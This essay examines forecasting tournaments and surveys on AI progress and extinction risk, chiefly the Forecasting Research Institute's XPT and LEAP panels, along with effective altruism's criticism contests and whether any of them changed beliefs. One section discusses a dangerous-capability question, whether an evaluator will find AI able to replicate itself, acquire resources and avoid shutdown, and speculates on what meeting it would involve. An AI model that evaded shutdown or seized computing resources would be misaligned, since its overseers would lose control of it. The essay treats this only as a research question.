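The two sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if this happened within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests soon, but would not be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

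Other claims concern policy. Both sides think that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models. They want governments to build the expertise to follow the industry and watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve AI. A government adviser could use this list without knowing which side was right about 2040.

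Careful wording of this kind can hide a disagreement. Two people can both accept that something is "possible" when one means 5 per cent and the other 80. People with very different expectations accepted the claim that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, had median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, and accepted it "only barely". Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. FRI insisted on numbers, which would have exposed this gap at once.

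The joint essay also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because its authors did not write down their beliefs before they started talking. The *AI 2027* team had pushed back its median dates by two to four years since April, but attributed this to events and to improvements in its forecasting model.

The essay grew out of a failure like FRI's. In July 2025 Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had paid to establish. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. FRI had looked for events by 2030 that would divide its two groups, and the best one explained only about a twentieth of their disagreement. In both cases, people who disagreed sharply about the long-term outcome expected much the same over the next few years, or at least could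 not name a near-term event that would decide between their views. Kapoor and colleagues said they were still working together on measurements that might do so.

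## How the forecasts turned out and whether anyone updated

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the price of hydrogen. FRI scored the forecasts that September and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The table draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

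| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result less than a 50% chance, but that was still two to four times the probability the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four happened mainly because language models improved faster than people expected, so their combined weight as evidence is probably much closer to that of a single result.

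Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected new technology to arrive sooner than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for language models but less accurate for hydrogen.

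Over all 38 questions, these differences almost cancelled out. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

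### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

FRI also checked whether the most accurate forecasters viewed the long-run risks differently. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that nearly everyone scored about the same, so the scores couldn't show whose judgement to trust on harder questions. The scores also mixed many subjects, and guessing the price of hydrogen correctly doesn't show insight into AI. And much of the dispute about extinction was never about the speed of progress. In 2022 the two groups stayed far apart on extinction even when the organisers told them to assume that AGI was coming. Benchmark results are weak evidence about whether governments would react in time or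 whether an AI system would want to kill anyone.

The result weakens an argument on each side. One reader of the 2023 study had given great weight to the superforecasters' doubts because of their record, but that record gave them no advantage on these questions, and on AI they did worse than the specialists. Worried researchers cannot claim that events have vindicated their estimates of extinction either, because the most accurate forecasters were no more likely to share those estimates than the least accurate.

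Earlier evidence suggests that specialists may at least learn faster about their own subject. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low. FRI's chief executive has written that he is underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities, and that the institute is trying to find out which individuals predict them best.

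The XPT influenced a funder in one way that had little to do with who was right about extinction. Participants had expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on benchmark scores. According to FRI's chief executive, these findings helped prompt Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests of AI. He was defending FRI's work on the EA Forum against a claim that forecasting gets too much money, so he had reason to stress its influence, but he added that the funder's public call cites the tournament. The call changed what Coefficient Giving would pay to measure, but it did not show that the funder had become more or less worried about AI.

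More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. FRI will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years, rather than three, hold different views about the risk of extinction by 2100, which will still be 70 years away.

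### The same people, asked again

In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to run until 2028. It is the best available source on whether recent progress has changed people's expectations, but a poor continuation of the XPT. LEAP's 339 experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists. The XPT had 32 AI specialists, and many of its experts already worked on existential risk. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, whereas the XPT's participants had months. LEAP's forecasters explain their answers, but FRI does not put them in teams to persuade one another.

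The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey repeated a question FRI had asked nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025, about how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question both times.

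| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved. In 2025 the superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, and in 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". The same people changed their stated beliefs on the same question, which rarely happened on the most divisive questions during the XPT's months of argument. Nobody had set out to persuade them, so the most likely cause is developments in AI between the two forecasts.

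However, about 74 per cent of those who answered twice stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point. The scale also measures importance, not danger, so a person could rate AI as important as electricity without expecting it to kill anyone.

FRI also asked the panel for the probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that could, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same summary describes the target differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.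 The experts and the superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80 per cent. Assuming that most panelists do come to agree, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. Someone who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and thinks half of that chance falls before 2050, gives it a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The experts put three quarters of their probability before 2065. If we include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, they think it becomes more likely than not somewhere in the late 2050s.

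The superforecasters were the sceptics in the XPT and now give an earlier date than the experts, but the difference is only three years and the experts are a different group. An economist who studies labour markets may well expect AGI later than the researchers who joined a tournament about human extinction. FRI's chief executive has said he was surprised by how few experts in AI industry, policy and other fields predict the kind of transformation that AI company leaders and people in AI safety commonly discuss. If he is right, the superforecasters' date may now be earlier partly because FRI found more conventional experts.

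Comparing two groups of superforecasters is difficult for similar reasons. Those who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave AGI a 12 per cent chance by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100. Forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters imply 40 per cent by 2047 and 80 per cent by 2100. Some of the increase probably reflects a real shift in opinion, but the two projects defined AGI differently, and it is unclear how many people took part in both.

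Both groups may still be too cautious about the near future. FRI asked about METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already more than four fifths of the rise the median expert expected by the end of the year.

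### Asking about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does not seem to have asked superforecasters again for the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the closest repeat, a set of questions FRI asked in May and June 2026. FRI used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as in the XPT, the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years. But it asked for forecasts under particular scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and its published highlights give only the experts' medians.

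| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The XPT's AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent without assuming any particular rate of progress. LEAP's median expert gave a lower figure even when assuming rapid progress. This fits the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried specialists, although LEAP's panel also includes many people who are not AI specialists.

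The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about the largest disasters, but not about smaller ones. They gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. Forecasters who disagreed about the worst case often disagreed about what would follow such an accident. Some expected it to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

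Combining the two columns into a single estimate requires knowing how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. FRI had seemed to publish such a figure the previous November.

### A percentage that was not a probability

When FRI announced LEAP's first results on the EA Forum on 10 November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A Forum user looked up the question and found that FRI had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened.

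The user first complained that respondents could not reject all three scenarios, and that even the slowest included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that could handle half of all freelance programming jobs lasting about eight hours. Respondents who expected much less than this had no scenario that fit their view. The user pointed to FRI's own earlier survey of the public, where changing the format had drastically lowered estimates of extinction risk. One of the LEAP researchers replied that this was a problem with measuring very small probabilities, and added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. He agreed that FRI should have described each figure as the chance that a scenario would be the best match of the three.

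He still defended calling the figures probabilities. About a week after the first post, the same user objected that the figures were shares of a future vote. A polling model that expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote does not give that candidate a 55 per cent chance of winning.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is only 10 per cent likely. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and 15 per cent to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or 22.5 per cent, so she would answer 23 per cent while believing something quite different from what FRI had reported. Even this assumes she worked out how FRI would score her, because her best answer depends on the scoring rule. If FRI penalises the square of the error, as it apparently did, her best answer is the average. If it penalised the size of the error,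 her best answer would be 15 per cent, the share she thinks most likely. Few people do this arithmetic during a survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question as asking for his own probability.

The user could not convince FRI alone, so they passed the argument to a better-known Forum writer, whose reputation and mathematics seemed more likely to persuade. By 2 December FRI had changed both the report and the Forum post to read that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. FRI's staff checked the writer's account of the error for factual mistakes before it was published.

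People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, so the researchers asked for a forecast of the panel's vote instead. They also objected that this was one question out of 18 and that their main findings had other support, which the critics accepted. But the correction could not show what respondents had meant, because some had probably answered the question FRI asked and others the question FRI reported. The critics wanted FRI to ask each expert for their own probability, and then separately for a forecast of the vote.

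This case is small but unusually easy to follow. FRI published a claim, unpaid readers showed that it was wrong, and about three weeks later FRI had replaced it with a true but less interesting statement. It kept the scenarios that had drawn the first complaint. The user's decision to find a more respected ally is less flattering, since the argument was just as good before.

A similar complaint came from outside the Forum a few months later. In February 2026 FRI summarised LEAP's forecasts of when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary left out qualifications that were in the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in how soon AI replaces its network of superforecasters, but its objection, like the earlier one, was based on comparing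 the headline with the full report.

### The crux about autonomous AI

The best crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration is a yes or no question, so its wording matters. In their glossary, Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as whether METR will report, before 2030, that AI has "the ability to autonomously replicate, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* allows the finding to come from METR or a similar group, and gives replication and avoiding shutdown as examples of dangerous capabilities. Both are short versions of a longer question, and they are not quite equivalent. A system that could copy itself but could not obtain money or computers would not meet the glossary's description, but it might count under the other version.

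One LessWrong reader was confused about how demanding the report's criteria were. An AI system might meet them just by surviving a shutdown because spare copies restart automatically, or it might have to break into secure, privately owned computing clusters and run across them. The reader thought doing the second with leading models, which need specialised hardware, would take a human team of engineers.

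It is unclear whether FRI or any of the 22 participants thinks the question's criteria have been met. FRI expected most of the study's questions to resolve in 2030. This one could resolve positively earlier, as soon as a qualifying group reached the conclusion, but it can't resolve negatively before the deadline. The question stays open until someone applies its full wording to a particular evaluation.

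LEAP's panelists gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that this did not count because the company had already released the models. Some panelists had taken Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached a threshold of dangerous capability. They may be right, but a company's decision about a product is not the same as an evaluator's finding about replication, resources and shutdown.

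A positive answer would also not show whether the participants had changed their minds. In 2023 Yael, in the concerned group, expected such a finding to make her much more worried, while the sceptic Blake expected it to make almost no difference to him. They made these predictions before they knew which system would be involved, how the evaluators would test it or how governments would respond. To find out whether their opinions changed as they expected, FRI would have to ask the same people again, as it did with LEAP. FRI has also left open how much more, if at all, people who prove right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

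## Changed beliefs or protected reputation: the cases compared

The simplest way to find out whether an exercise changed people's beliefs is to ask them the same question before and after it, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was the only organiser that did so systematically. The table compares seven projects on this and four other points: whether funding or decisions changed, who paid for the project and who judged it, whether anyone took up criticism that later proved right, and whether people publicly cited the project as a defence.

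| Project | Beliefs changed? | Money or decisions moved? | Who paid; who judged | Took up criticism that proved right? | Cited as a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA criticism contest, 2022 | A few judges said so, from memory | GiveWell trimmed its deworming estimate | FTX Future Fund; mostly EA insiders | No prize for the warning about relying on Bankman-Fried | A magazine took it as a sign of openness |
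| GiveWell's contest, 2022 | Yes, on points GiveWell listed | Small revisions | GiveWell; GiveWell | No clear case | No clear case |
| Future Fund AI prize, 2022 | Nobody could tell | No, the fund collapsed | Future Fund; its staff, with superforecasters as a check | Ended too soon | The same magazine mentioned it |
| Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, 2023 | Not by much, on the organiser's account | No known grant | Open Philanthropy; its staff | Still open | Its organiser called such contests good for the community |
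| Superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, 2023 | "Somewhat", with no new figure | None known | Open Philanthropy; Carlsmith replied | Still open | A Forum commenter called it an outside check |
| XPT, 2022 | Measured: hardly at all on extinction | Helped to prompt a call for better AI tests, says FRI | Other funders; scoring rules and teammates | Experts came closer on AI progress; extinction still open | FRI suggested superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink |
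| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Measured: slightly, mostly because of news | None known | Open Philanthropy; each participant | Still open | FRI called it a follow-up to criticism of the XPT |

### Records, errors and money

The wider EA contest had a reasonable excuse for not measuring beliefs. Its 341 entries ranged from deworming to population ethics, and nobody could have asked the judges about every topic in advance. Open Philanthropy had only two questions, so it lacked that excuse. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, managed to poll a lecture audience anonymously twice in one evening, using a QR code.

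The projects also did more to correct specific errors than to change basic beliefs. GiveWell could correct its deworming estimate because somebody was responsible for the spreadsheet that contained the mistake, and the critics could point to a shrinking gain in the trial's own data. Nobody is responsible in the same way for the belief that AI is the most important problem. A less flattering explanation is that GiveWell could make the correction without changing its staff, methods or recommended charities, whereas a funder that fully accepted Gloor's view of our duties to future people might have had to reconsider why it worked on extinction at all.

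It is also harder to make a conclusive case against foundational assumptions. Lin admitted that she had not shown that today's kinds of AI system could not scale, and Gloor was arguing about ethics, which trial data cannot settle. If sweeping criticisms are usually less conclusive, even a completely open-minded funder will accept fewer of them. Telling these explanations apart would require a fundamental criticism as well supported as the one about deworming, and the contests did not clearly produce one.

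Criticism of institutions seems to have failed at a later stage. Cremer wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* that when she pointed out the growing pressure to conform, she met "appraisal, agreement, and a refusal to do much about it". If so, her listeners had changed their minds, or at least said they had, but did little about the problem.

Most of the money for testing the case for AI risk came from people who already believed it, with the XPT as a partial exception. Few others have a reason to pay for such tests, since people who dismiss the risk of extinction by AI will not spend much on estimating it.

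The funders also chose the questions, which were about how likely a catastrophe was or when AGI would arrive. None was about whether the funders favoured people who agreed with them.

Cremer reported that in 2019 someone leaked her a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that scored its conference attendees on a measure called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Candidates could gain points for being "value-aligned" and for an IQ above 120. People who worked on poverty or climate change got low scores, and those who worked on AI or for EA organisations got the highest. The person behind the measure told her that CEA had discarded it. In Griffes's Forum thread about her article, one reply compared the draft to the databases that Greenpeace and most companies keep on possible supporters. Another user doubted that those databases usually include guesses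 at people's IQs.

A discarded draft shows that somebody at CEA had thought of agreement as part of a person's value to the movement, but it doesn't show whom CEA actually favoured. An essay contest can do little about that way of thinking, because most of the judges already belonged to the same institutions.

### What it means when nobody moves

Participants may barely change their forecasts because they have already taken the arguments into account, so little movement is not strong evidence that they are closed-minded. Suppose a newcomer gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. She hears an argument that holds up, which she thinks is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds double to one to two, and her probability rises to 33 per cent. A researcher who heard the same argument five years ago has already made this adjustment, so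 he should not change his forecast when he hears it again. A researcher who refuses to listen won't change his forecast either, and an observer who sees only their forecasts cannot tell the two apart.

The Harvard poll gives a rough idea of how much familiarity matters. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

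About 180 people came, and 89 answered the poll both before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The median answer rose from 40 to 60 per cent to 60 to 80 per cent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. How much people's answers changed depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject.

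| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity had no significant relation to how worried people were, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further. This fits the idea that arguments lose most of their force once people know them. It also partly defends Open Philanthropy's judges and the XPT's experts, who had probably already met many of the objections.

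It is not a strong defence, because the poll covers one event and the speaker co-wrote both the study and the book he was promoting. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after it. The poll also asked about familiarity only at the end, so people surprised by the talk might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, which is far too few to establish a trend. The poll cannot show whether the other eight had weighed the arguments or stopped listening, so the original puzzle remains.

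The newcomers' readiness to change their minds may not be a virtue. Their confidence rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after an hour mainly with one advocate, and nobody asked them again a month later. A higher estimate of the risk also may not change what someone does about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low compared with other concerns.

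Familiarity with the arguments cannot explain all the results of the forecasting projects either. Scott Alexander suspected that many XPT participants were new to them. If so, months of discussion should have moved those participants much as the talk moved the Harvard newcomers, but the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk hardly changed. Unlike the Harvard audience, the superforecasters had spent months hearing both sides, and they may have been right not to change their estimates.

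How people respond to news is a better guide to whether they are open-minded. By that measure, FRI's concerned group in 2023 and its superforecasters in 2026 both look fairly open-minded.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

A dissenter can also help a group without converting anyone. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied how hearing disagreement affects people's thinking. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from one of her books, describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people agreed with her that it should be low. Another person either agreed as well or argued for a high award. In some groups this dissenter gave her true opinion, and in others the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The researchers had prepared all the messages in advance, so the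 arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them, separating each person's own ideas from paraphrases of what others had written.

In an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested three versions of the role. Participants knew that one devil's advocate believed the position she had been told to argue, knew that another did not, and did not know what the third believed. A sincere dissenter who spoke up without being assigned the role stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three, including the devil's advocate who believed her own case.

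This casts doubt on Janis's advice to appoint a devil's advocate, and on paying people to red-team a plan whatever they think of it. Nemeth explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that it is hard to argue properly with someone who is pretending. Gavin Leech described a related side effect of the EA contest in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. The organisers had accidentally encouraged people to present small improvements and ordinary disagreements as "capital-c Criticisms", more hostile than they really were. Readers who suspect that a critic is performing for a prize may respond by defending their existing views, and the movement could end up with better arguments for what it already believed.

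Contestants probably seldom argued for views they didn't hold. The Happier Lives Institute was already checking GiveWell's work before the contest, and Bates's and Lin's entries seem sincere. But sincere criticism doesn't always persuade. The economists who reviewed Open Philanthropy's growth report plainly meant what they wrote, and Karnofsky still came away more confident.

The forecasting projects deserve more credit under Nemeth's findings, because their sceptics really thought extinction by AI very unlikely and their concerned participants really were worried. Nemeth measured the ideas people produced after hearing dissent. FRI's nearest equivalent was the two sides' lists of best arguments, which largely matched. However, her experiments were short exercises among strangers, so we can learn little from them about people who have worked on a subject for ten years and draw a salary from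 it.

Nemeth also argued in the interview that the power of a majority lies in its unanimity, so one open challenge frees other people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. That is perhaps the best argument for a public contest in a community where a dozen people had thanked Cremer only in private. The contest allowed pseudonyms and rewarded some sharp attacks on powerful organisations, but *Doing EA Better* still appeared anonymously three months after the results.

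### Who cited the exercises, and why

People used EA's openness to criticism as a defence before the contest existed. When Cremer and Kemp announced *Democratising Risk* on the Forum in December 2021, they reported that some people had called their critique invalid because the community already welcomed criticism. They also wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the dispute over the paper. This is the clearest example of that defence, though the account comes from the people whose critique was dismissed.

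It is hard to find clear examples of a defender citing the 2022 contest to rebut a charge of cultishness or groupthink. The remarks in MIT Technology Review came from a journalist, and Schukraft praised the Future Fund's contest while announcing his own. Leech expected academic papers about EA to "help us fight groupthink", but he was talking to other effective altruists about a problem he thought they had, and he immediately complained that nearly all the papers submitted were years out of date.

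There is better evidence that the contest became part of EA's reputation among its own members. The Forum analysis that counted only four real criticisms of EA among the winners began by granting that the movement was known for taking criticism well. Its author thought the reputation partly deserved, and cited the prize money and the 490 posts under the Forum's tag for criticism of EA. Members may have made the same argument more freely in conversation, or to students and donors, where it would leave no record.

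Accusations that the contest was for show are easier to find, but most come from people close to the movement. Mowshowitz began *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* by praising the organisers for paying for public criticism. He thought the exercise worth doing as long as it did not create a story that the deeper criticism he wanted had already been "handled". One Forum commenter, who heard about the contest after it closed, feared that giving prizes to the best entries would let people disregard the rest, and preferred a suggestion box that was always open.

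Cremer made the best-known accusation, but she did not accept the cult label. She wrote that most groups foster cohesion, and that calling EA a cult distracts from the more interesting question of how easily status can change a person's idea of what it means to be good.

Outside critics with large audiences mostly attacked EA's ideas, money and power rather than its criticism contest. In *Selling "longtermism"*, published in Salon nine days after the contest closed, Torres (2022) argued that marketing and brand management were crucial to MacAskill and the longtermist movement. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published in WIRED, Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement was driving AI research and helping to create a race to build harmful systems. The New Atlantis called the charity-evaluating side of the movement "Normie EA" and described it as the face that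 EA likes to show the world. Each of these writers was suspicious of EA's influence or its public image, so a contest for self-criticism would have been an obvious target.

If the contest was meant to impress outsiders, it doesn't seem to have impressed these outsiders. It may have better reassured members with doubts, who could tell themselves that the movement must be listening to its critics because it paid them.

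### Three readings of the same record

The projects can be read as sincere inquiry with small effects, because the organisers did things that a publicity campaign would have avoided. Vaintrob wrote to a statistics blog at Columbia University to find entrants who were not much involved in EA, whom she could not reach through the Forum, as the blog's *Contest for critically engaging with effective altruism* (2022) records. The judges rewarded attacks on their own employers, Beckstead published the figures that would have revealed a change of mind, and Carlsmith printed the superforecasters' much lower estimates next to his own.

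Sincere disputes also normally produce small effects, even among the scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed, most of whom had no movement to protect. A journalist who reviewed FRI's 2023 study still did not know how worried to be about AI, but felt he better understood why the question was hard. That understanding is a real gain that would not show up in anyone's probability estimate.

This reading is hardest to reconcile with the fact that, after the prizes, neither CEA nor Open Philanthropy seems to have publicly tracked whether the criticism showed it was wrong, as people who want to know that usually do.

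The argument that the organisations were protecting their reputations rests on how little they put at risk, and it does not require anyone to have lied. Open Philanthropy's essay prizes came to less than a thousandth of the $260 million it had reportedly spent on AI risk by October 2022. The EA contest committed no organisation to anything, while Cremer's reforms, which would have taken some control from the movement's leaders, were not adopted. An organisation that wanted to look open without giving up power would choose essays over votes. It would also make small, genuine corrections like the one on deworming, because a defence that includes real concessions is much harder to attack. President Johnson's tame critic of the Vietnam War helped protect his administration in a similar way.

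However, a movement concerned mainly with its image would probably not have paid for forecasts that gave its opponents a credible one-in-a-thousand figure to quote. Refusing Cremer's reforms does not prove bad faith either. A funder might oppose democratic grant-making because it expects voters to choose worse projects, and it might be right.

Both accounts could be true of different people. Vaintrob and her colleagues wrote that they did not want a performance, but they could not control what others said about the contest once it was over. A member who has never read an entry can still tell a critic that EA pays people to criticise it. This can happen without anyone planning it. The contest's organisers could not change most grants, the grant-makers did not run the contest, and the person using it to win an argument may have had no connection to either. Mowshowitz had worried about this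 kind of defence before the entries closed, and Cremer and Kemp had met an earlier version of it.

This mixed reading is attractive partly because it is hard to refute, since it can credit every sincere act to the organisers and blame every boast on somebody else. To be useful, it should predict that people often cite the exercises without being able to name anything that changed. So far the public record contains one good example, from before the contest, and a few ambiguous remarks since. The reading also fits some projects better than others. GiveWell answered its contest's winners in public, which left little room for anyone to use the contest as a shield.
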